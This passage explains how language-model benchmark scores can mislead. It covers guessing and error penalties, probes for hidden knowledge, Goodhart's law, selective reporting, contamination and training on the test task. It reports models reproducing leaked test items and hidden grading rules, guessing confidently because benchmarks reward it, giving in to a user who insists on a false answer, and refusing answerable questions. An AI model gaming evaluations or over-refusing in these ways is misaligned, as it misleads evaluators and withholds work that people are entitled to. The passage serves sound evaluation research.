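Almost all the models scored higher when the test included only facts, or only claims about the physical world. They scored lower on figures of speech and on claims about social life. A developer could therefore raise a model's common-sense score just by putting more statements about plants and fewer about success in the test.

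Lower scores on statements about social life don't necessarily mean that the models know less about it. People also agree with one another more about facts and the physical world, so the majority view is a less reliable answer key for other statements. Of the 21 people who rated the statement about showing up, 12 agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed and lost credit, although it correctly predicted that most people would agree. If 57% of the wider population agrees, as in this sample, most people on about a quarter of new 21-person panels would disagree, and Claude's answer would then count as common sense.

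## Guessing, declining to answer, and knowledge the answer does not show

Accuracy gives a model full credit for a lucky guess and no credit for a fact it has learned but fails to state. A score can therefore be higher or lower than the share of answers the model knows. A classical correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items relies on a strong assumption.

### Correcting a score for guesses

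The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer to an item or knows nothing about it and picks one of the $m$ options at random. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, it gets those right along with one in $m$ of the rest, so its accuracy $a$ is

$$a = k+\frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k=\frac{ma-1}{m-1}.$$

An accuracy of 70% on four-option items gives $k$ = (2.8 − 1)/3 = 60%. Out of 100 items, the model knew 60 and guessed on the other 40, getting ten of those right. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer gives the same result, since 70 − 30/3 = 60.

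The assumption of random guessing fails when a model has partial knowledge or a misconception. Balepur and colleagues found that models often ruled out false options in their written reasoning, and ruling out two of four options doubles the chance of a correct guess. A model with a firm misconception picks a wrong option without guessing. All three models below score 70%, and the correction gives 60% for each.

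| What the model does on 100 four-option items | Right answers | Answers it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 60, guesses blindly on 40 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 60 |
| Knows 40, rules out two options on the other 60 and guesses | 40 + 30 = 70 | 40 |
| Knows 70, has a misconception about the other 30 | 70 + 0 = 70 | 70 |

Item response models, which a later section covers, can estimate the effect of guessing from the data instead of fixing it at 1/*m*. If every model answers every item, the simple correction never changes their ranking. For example, it lowers 70% to 60% and 80% to 73%, so the model with the higher score stays ahead. Rankings can change if models are allowed to decline to answer.

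### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a model assigns its best answer a probability $p$ of being right, then under right-or-wrong marking its expected score is $p$ points for answering and zero for declining, so it should always answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K all give no credit for declining. The incentive is clearest on multiple-choice items, where even a model that knows nothing gains by picking a letter. On open questions, a guess is unlikely to be right unless the model has some relevant information.

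A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering pays when

$$p-L(1-p)>0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The examiner's deduction of a third of a point gives a threshold of 25%, which is the chance that a blind guess among four options is correct, so a model that can rule out even one option should guess.

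Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used this reasoning to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They argue that some of these errors begin in initial training, because a model can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as most people's birthdays, if it has barely seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model with only initial training to make up at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to decline instead, but developers choose data and methods by their effect on benchmark scores, and most benchmarks favour guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

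The published version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports a test of two OpenAI models on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The models answered the questions first with no mention of scoring, then with an instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
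|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini had the higher accuracy without the instruction to guess, but GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead with it, so GPT-5-mini's earlier deficit came from declining more often rather than knowing less. GPT-5-mini also seems to have declined mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When free to decline, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the scores for the first two rows would be −4.8 and −56.2.

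### Does accuracy discourage caution?

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models to show how judging models only by accuracy could discourage developers from reducing false answers. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it raised the model's average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when the researchers deducted a point for every error. The other three models also had lower accuracy and higher average scores with the safeguard.

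The researchers propose an "open rubric", which means stating the scoring rule in the prompt. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score when errors were penalized. Every model's score also improved when errors carried no penalty, but there the researchers had replaced the safeguard with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers, so that improvement did not come from declining to answer.

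Stating the rule also didn't make the models good at estimating their chances of answering correctly. When told that the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Still, the instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%. Its knowledge hadn't changed, so comparing the accuracy of a model that often declines to answer with that of one that usually guesses can be badly misleading.

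These experiments show which behaviour ranking models by accuracy would reward, but not how much this has influenced developers. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI, where three of the four researchers have worked, released it even though it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions. The incentive is more direct when a benchmark is also used for training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites reinforcement learning on GSM8K, where a response without a matching number gets no reward, whether it is a wrong guess or an honest refusal.

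A model can also decline too often. *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes questions that a model should answer with questions that it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined all of the second kind, but it also declined 36% of the first. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest overall reliability, declining 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B was right on 41% of the answerable questions, compared with 48% for Qwen3.5-9B, but it declined only 11% of the others. A benchmark that counted only false answers would have favoured Qwen3-8B despite its unnecessary refusals. Counting only right answers would have placed Llama-3-8B close to Qwen3.5-9B, even though Llama-3-8B rarely declined the questions it should have.

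Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the open rubric is also limited because users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A test that states the penalty measures whether a model can follow a scoring rule, but people may care more about how the model behaves without one.

### Rankings on a test that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. Models answer open questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without searching the web. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining earns zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

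The penalty changed the order of the leading models when the test came out. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Anthropic led on the penalised score because its models gave fewer wrong answers. On a later version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 56%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest penalised score, 33, with an accuracy of 55%.

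Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on both accuracy and net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. At its highest effort setting, it has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, and two of its lower settings take the next two places on each list. In November 2025, the best net scores were only slightly above zero. The real gain is probably larger than the difference in scores, because v1.1 drops questions that had become too easy.

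The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is also among the three lowest, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, even if that is most of the test. Fable knows the most, but its scores imply about 12 wrong answers and 9 refusals or partial answers per 100 questions, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

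The hallucination rate can rise when a model answers one more question correctly. If a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals turns one refusal into a right answer, its rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra right answer would therefore lower the two measures' combined contribution to the index from 10.04 points to 10.00. The net score doesn't have this problem, since a right answer always raises it.

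### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Error penalties address answers that a model gives without knowing. Knowledge that a model has but doesn't show in its answer is harder to measure, because the evaluator has to find it some other way. As the first section explained, Gekhman and colleagues did this by comparing a model's internal ranking of right and wrong answers with a ranking based on its outputs.

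They used about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing. They then scored every answer in four ways. Three used the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth used a probe, a classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

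One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The example has two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Pairs with the right answer ahead |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
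| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first. Such cases made up 9% of all questions, or 7.2% under a stricter count that included only cases where the model produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

The probe can't have learned these facts in training, because the researchers trained it on other questions, but it could have learned shortcuts. Products often carry their maker's name, so a probe that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would also get all eight Volvo pairs right. That shortcut is much less useful for questions about spouses and record labels. Chance could contribute too, since a random ranking puts the right answer first one time in five if there are four wrong candidates,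 but one time in 101 if there are a hundred.

Another possible flaw would have made this finding harder to obtain. The probe's training examples paired the model's top answer, when it was correct, with wrong answers sampled at random, so the probe may have merely learned to recognise likely answers. If it had, answers that the model never gives would have ranked near the bottom.

Little of this hidden knowledge was easy to use. The three models averaged 21.2% accuracy when they gave their most likely answer and 23.7% when the probe chose among 1,000 sampled answers. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the reference answer to samples that lacked it, so most of the potential gain depended on the researchers supplying the answer.

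### The right answer among the top five

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for hidden knowledge without training a probe. Its measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the model's $k$ most probable tokens. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B scored 17.2% on Hits@1 and 57.9% on Hits@5. The researchers conclude that the model stores far more knowledge than its answers show.

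Even a model that is guessing is more likely to be right in five tries than in one. Suppose, as in the correction for guessing, that the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and for the rest has $m$ equally likely candidates, one of which is right. Its top token is right with probability $k+(1-k)/m$, and one of its top five is right with probability $k+5(1-k)/m$. Setting these equal to 17.2% and 57.9% gives $k$ ≈ 7% and $m$ ≈ 9, so a model that knew about 7% of the answers and guessed among about nine candidates for the rest would produce both results. Nine is plausible if many questions ask for something like a language or a country. Narrowing an answer down to nine candidates takes some knowledge, but much less than knowing the answer.

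The matching rule makes lucky hits more likely. A token counts as correct if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "the" or "and" would count as a hit for "Netherlands". Some other results also look strange for a measure of knowledge. With $k$ = 100, Llama-3-8B scored 67.8% on well-known books, while the much larger Llama-3-70B scored only 44.2%. On DBpedia, the smaller model scored 90.5% for the best-known entities and 87.1% for the most obscure, although models usually know much less about obscure things. Tao and colleagues take the first result as evidence that larger models don't necessarily remember more, but it could equally mean that Hits@100 measures something other than memory. An evaluator could estimate the share of lucky hits by matching each question's tokens against the answer to a different question of the same type.

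Part of the rise comes simply from uninformative answers. The prompt allowed the model to answer "unsure", and more than half of Llama-3-8B's responses on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. The top token in such a response can't be a hit, but the second- or third-ranked token can.

The researchers blocked the response "unsure" to test whether a model would then answer correctly. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 9.8% to 13.6% on the best-known entities and from 5.1% to 7.6% on the most obscure. The largest gain for any model was 11.8 points. So a cautious prompt suppresses some correct answers, but far fewer than one would expect from the 41-point rise in Hits@k. Blocking "unsure" can't recover a correct answer when the model gives a wrong one instead, so these gains are a lower bound on the correct answers the model could have given but didn't.

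### One question, a hundred responses

Sampling a model repeatedly can reveal a lot about what it knows, even if we don't look at its probabilities. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 responses to each question, spread over 20 paraphrases, and sorted the results into five states. The table shows what each state might look like for one question with three options.

| State | Right option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Chance that one response is right |
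|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently correct | 90 | 6 | 4 | 90% |
| Conflicting, including the right answer | 46 | 45 | 9 | 46% |
| Absent | 34 | 33 | 33 | 34% |
| Conflicting, all wrong | 8 | 47 | 45 | 8% |
| Consistently wrong | 5 | 88 | 7 | 5% |

A benchmark that takes one response per question scores it 1 or 0, and a model could get either score whether it usually answers the question correctly, has no idea, or holds a firm misconception. These cases call for different remedies. Sampling several responses and taking the most common answer helps a model that is usually right, does not reliably help one that has no idea, and makes a wrong answer more likely from one with a firm misconception.

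KScope assigns the states with a series of statistical tests. Knowledge is absent if significantly more than half of the responses are refusals or fall outside the options, or if the valid responses don't differ significantly from an even split. Otherwise, the procedure discards the less likely options until two remain, then tests whether one is clearly ahead. The state is consistent if one is, and conflicting if not.

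This distinguishes cases that a general measure of uncertainty would merge. Splits of 45–45–10 and 60–20–20 have almost the same entropy, but the first has two equally common answers, while the second has one that is clearly the most common. The labels are less strict than they sound, however. A model with the second split counts as consistently correct if its most common answer is right, even though 40% of its responses are wrong. A split of 42–30–28 counts as absent knowledge, because 100 responses are too few to tell it from guessing.

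Pooling a model's answers across paraphrases also loses information. A model that always gives one answer under ten phrasings and another under the other ten is classed as conflicting, and so is a model whose answers vary under every phrasing. Across nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, Xiao and colleagues found that consistent states were more common than conflicting ones, and that the conflicting ones usually included the right answer.

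Earlier turns in a conversation can also hide what a model knows. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then had a simulated user insist on a false answer for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 300 of 313 questions. When asked again, it was right 8% of the time in the same conversation and 89% of the time in a new one. The question was worded differently in these two tests, but a smaller experiment that used the same wording also found a large gap, with 16 of 46 answers right after the full conversation and 42 right without the argument. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave in almost as often (92.5%) but answered correctly every time when asked again in the same conversation. A wrong answer after an argument is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know the fact.

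### Does knowledge count if only a probe can find it?

In the cases from Dutta and colleagues, anyone can recover the right answer by starting a new conversation. Crediting a model with knowing an answer is much more controversial when the model never gives that answer and only a trained classifier can detect it.

Gekhman and colleagues argue that knowledge a model's answers don't show should still count, and they compare it to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People who can't recall a name may recognise it at once, and we don't usually say that they never knew it. The study's test was also stricter than those in earlier work with probes, because the probe had to rank the right answer above all the wrong candidates for the same question. A classifier that labels single statements true or false might only detect how unsure the model is, and it is possible to know that one answer is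 wrong without knowing which is right.

The main objection is that a model may contain information without using it. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, show why containing information and using it need separate tests. They asked Qwen 2.5 3B which continent a country is in, and altered its internal activity while it worked out the answer. They could identify the country from the model's early layers, but altering that signal began to affect the answer only in later layers, after the signal had grown stronger. Their experiment concerns how a model looks up a fact that it can state, so it doesn't settle whether the facts in *Inside-Out* are usable. It does show that a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe detects.

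Some evidence suggests that models can use part of the knowledge their answers don't show. In all of Gekhman and colleagues' tests, asking the model whether each candidate answer was true ranked the candidates better than using the model's probability of writing them. This method requires no access to the model's internals. Reasoning before answering also helped models recall facts in experiments by Calderon and colleagues. There is good reason to count knowledge as the model's own if a different question or more reasoning can bring it out.

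The remaining cases, where only the probe succeeds, shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of how well the model will answer questions, because it won't give those answers. But they matter to a developer who wants to know whether a model has retained private information, because the model may have retained the information without stating it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues raise the concern that knowledge hidden during testing could surface later.

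## What happens to a score when models are built to raise it

Wording, answer format and guessing would affect benchmark scores even if nobody tried to raise the scores. But developers do try, because scores influence which models people use and which training methods a laboratory keeps. Goodhart's law, described in the first section, predicts that this pressure will weaken the link between score and knowledge. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It separates the goal (here, a model's knowledge) from the metric used as a proxy for it (a benchmark score).

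In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. If a laboratory tests ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, its score probably reflects luck as well as ability.

The extremal form of Goodhart's law occurs when score and knowledge are related over the ordinary range but not at the top. On a benchmark with some faulty items, models first improve their scores by solving the sound ones. Once they solve nearly all of those, further gains have to come from the faulty items, and a model may be marked correct on those only if it has memorized the answer key.

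In the causal form, an intervention raises the score without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, after which the scores on two tests become less closely related. Similarly, training a model on the multiple-choice format can raise its MMLU score without teaching it any of the subjects in MMLU.

In the adversarial form, an evaluator wants to find out which model knows most, but a developer may just want the highest score. A developer who knows that readers will judge by the published score can test many versions in private and publish only the best result.

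### The best of ten equal versions

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional form as a metric equal to the goal plus random noise, $M = G + \varepsilon$. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores them with a standard error of 2 points. A benchmark of about 525 items would give an error of this size. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about

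$$70 + 1.54 \times 2 \approx 73.1.$$

If the developer reports only this score, the model appears about 3 points better than it is. The excess would be 1.1 points with two versions and 5.0 points with a hundred.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If all ten versions answer the same items, an unusually easy set raises every score, so it doesn't help any one version stand out. If this shared luck accounts for half the error variance, the excess from picking the best of ten falls to about 2.2 points.

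Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, since versions usually differ in ability. The mistake is to believe its score. If true accuracies are normally distributed with a variance of $\sigma_G^2$ around a mean of $\mu$, and the noise has a variance of $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma^2}\,(M-\mu).$$

If the versions' true accuracies and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points, a version that scores 6 points above average is probably only about 3 points better than average. Testing the chosen version on new items removes this upward bias.

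### Choosing by score and publishing the best

Developers choose prompts, training data and saved versions of a model by their scores. Du and colleagues' experiment with 20 prompts showed how easily luck can decide such a choice. The choice of training data can matter even more. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Much of that variation may reflect real differences in ability, because a model can learn more from some datasets than from others.

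A developer can measure how much of a score is due to luck by choosing the best model version on half of the benchmark's items and then scoring it on the other half. If it does clearly worse on the second half, it was chosen partly because it happened to suit the first. Outsiders can't do this because they rarely know how many versions the developer tried.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. At the time, the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only their preferred model's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model should win about 64% of votes against a rival rated 100 points lower.

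If the variants' scores are normally distributed, a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Some of that spread could reflect real differences in how much voters like each variant. The researchers therefore also entered variants on the real site, and found that a developer could gain an advantage even with identical models, whose scores differ only by luck. The Arena measures preference rather than accuracy, but the same selection effect applies to any noisy score.

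### Test items in the training data

Contamination can give a model the answers along with the questions. A developer can check for it by comparing the training data with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Checking for similar meanings matters because a paraphrase can give away an answer without sharing a long string of words with the original.

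Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have to test the model. In 2024, researchers wrote new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K and checked whether scores fell. More recent tests look for direct evidence in what a model writes.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open-weight base models, which have had only initial training. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, then kept writing after it had answered. Base models tend to continue with more questions in the same format, but some of these models wrote out real questions from the same test with their reference answers, neither of which was in the prompt. The study counted an item as leaked only if the whole question, its options or context, and the answer all matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

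Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example", and 80.1% of GSM8K. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA. Such matches are hard to explain without exposure to the test, except on WinoGrande, where sentences come in nearly identical pairs and a model given one can write the other. All four models matched 13–14% of that benchmark.

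The researchers then recalculated each model's average over the 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced item wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Reproduced items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last, but the adjustment assumes that it would have got every reproduced item wrong, so the adjusted average doesn't estimate what it would have scored without the leak. On GSM8K, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, out of a possible 19.9%, which means ERNIE solved about 86% of the problems it didn't reproduce. If it had solved the others at the same rate, its original score would have been about 5 points lower, not 74. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives 97% on the items it didn't reproduce, compared with 98.6% overall.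 Either the leak added little to these scores, or ERNIE had also trained on the remaining items but didn't reproduce them.

Measuring the effect of exposure requires controlling which items a model is trained on. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this with 2,048 invented programming tasks. Each had four options, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model couldn't work out from the task. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest. Every task therefore had one result with exposure and one without.

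Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and language. The gains were almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and were still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed the names and structure of the data or code. Rewording a leaked benchmark therefore doesn't remove the advantage, and a model that scores as well on the reworded version may still have trained on the original. These effect sizes don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because training repeated each fact 32 times in each of two formats, and an unexposed model could only guess, whereas a model can solve many GSM8K problems it has never seen.

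Contamination can also involve the marking rules. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents command-line tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that seemed to come from the hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the models were prompted to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules for 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 for 6. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gave no vocal ranges, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A model judge identified these cases, and some could be informed guesses, since choral singing has customary ranges. A more capable model may also guess better, though that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

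### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that engineers had selected from an older benchmark. For each problem, a model must fix a reported issue in an open-source Python project and pass tests it can't see. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it advised other developers to do the same.

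Progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

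About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because a model could score higher than that only by passing tests that coding skill alone is unlikely to satisfy.

A model that has memorized a task's original fix can pass tests for details that the task description does not spell out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three other models about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini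 3 Flash all reproduced specific details of some original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

The audit is stronger evidence against the benchmark than the recitations are. Faulty tests make scores less meaningful for any model, including one that has never seen the problems. The recitations prove some exposure to the problems, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points it added. The research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar verdict and labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it questioned models in the same way and found fewer and milder cases of contamination. No model recited a complete fix.

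### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise a score by training on the same kind of task without using the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers add question-and-answer data to a model's initial training, while others choose the mixture of training texts by its effect on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an open version of this practice, in which researchers trained a classifier to find documents similar to benchmark examples and kept the top 10% of the text. The practice is harder to judge than contamination because such documents may teach a model real facts as well as raise its score.

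One way to detect whether a model has been fitted too closely to a benchmark is to change the tasks slightly. MaxxBench does this with 89 coding tasks, altering the requirements or the starting code and updating the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have fitted the original tasks too closely, but the altered tasks may also be harder. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test a model that had never trained for the original tasks.

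Another method is to give every model the same extra training and see whether the differences remain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. They fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in initial training, $c_e$ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above the chance level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the newer models' advantage for the same amount of computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers trained all the models on the same multiple-choice or mathematics data, the advantage fell to 0.5 points on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

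They also recreated the advantage by training only the older models on the task data, which raised those models' scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead with likelihood scoring, but they had a large one when the same questions were presented in MMLU's multiple-choice format. If the newer models had simply memorised the items, they should have been ahead with likelihood scoring too.

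The results for MMLU are more convincing than those for GSM8K. The extra data for MMLU came from other multiple-choice tests, and Wang and Heckel note that it consists largely of reading comprehension. The older models are unlikely to have learned much law or medicine from it, so they probably already knew more than their original scores suggested. The mathematics data contained about 600,000 examples, and the older models may well have learned some mathematics from them. If so, part of the newer models' lead on GSM8K was a real difference in ability, which the older models made up by learning from the extra training.

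### The case for trusting rankings

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of that study, also defends benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He says accuracy figures are fragile, but a benchmark's ranking of models often holds up on new data. Researchers mostly need the ranking, because they use benchmarks to decide which of two methods is better.

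The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For years, researchers chose image-recognition methods by their scores on the same ImageNet test images. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Each gain on the old test also went with a slightly larger gain on the new one. If later models had won by fitting the old images, their gains would have been smaller on the new test.

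Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt went further in 2024 with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different, with other categories and noisier images from the web. They took well-known model designs developed for ImageNet and trained them from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar improvements from one to the next. Years of work to raise scores on one benchmark had apparently produced methods that were better in general.

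Rankings can be more stable than accuracies because many errors affect every model. If the new images are harder, all the scores fall but the order stays the same. This holds only if the error is about the same size for each model. That was reasonable to expect for ImageNet because the models had trained on the same images. Language models train on different and often secret data, so some are better prepared for a given benchmark than others.

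### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether giving language models equal preparation would make their rankings agree across benchmarks. They took 61 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that came with training data. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training data, 1,464 copies in all, and ranked the models before and after this training.

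They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ. If $C$ pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, on average, two benchmarks ranked 24% of model pairs differently before the training and 12% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

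The extra training might have created this agreement instead of revealing it. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted texts written in 2025, after all the models were released. For base models, the rankings on this measure before the extra training agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (average τ of 0.78), so the training seems to have brought out differences that already existed. The agreement was weaker for models that had also been trained as assistants (τ of 0.51), perhaps because that training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

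The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes agreement easier. Much of the common ranking may just reflect size and training computation. The averages give little reason to expect the same agreement among today's leading models, which are much closer together and whose developers often don't let outsiders train them.

The method also depends on finding suitable training data. Wang and Heckel propose a version that needs only one labelled example. The model first trains on that example, then on the unlabelled test questions, where it is rewarded for matching its own most common answer. To check that this didn't simply fit the test, they trained on half of the questions and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

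They applied this procedure to a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and several variants that other teams had trained to reason better. The variants had led the original model by an average of 27 points, and this lead almost disappeared. One variant, trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1, stayed ahead, so not every gain came from familiarity with the task. The 27-point figure came from scores in different papers, so some of it may reflect differences in how those teams ran their tests.

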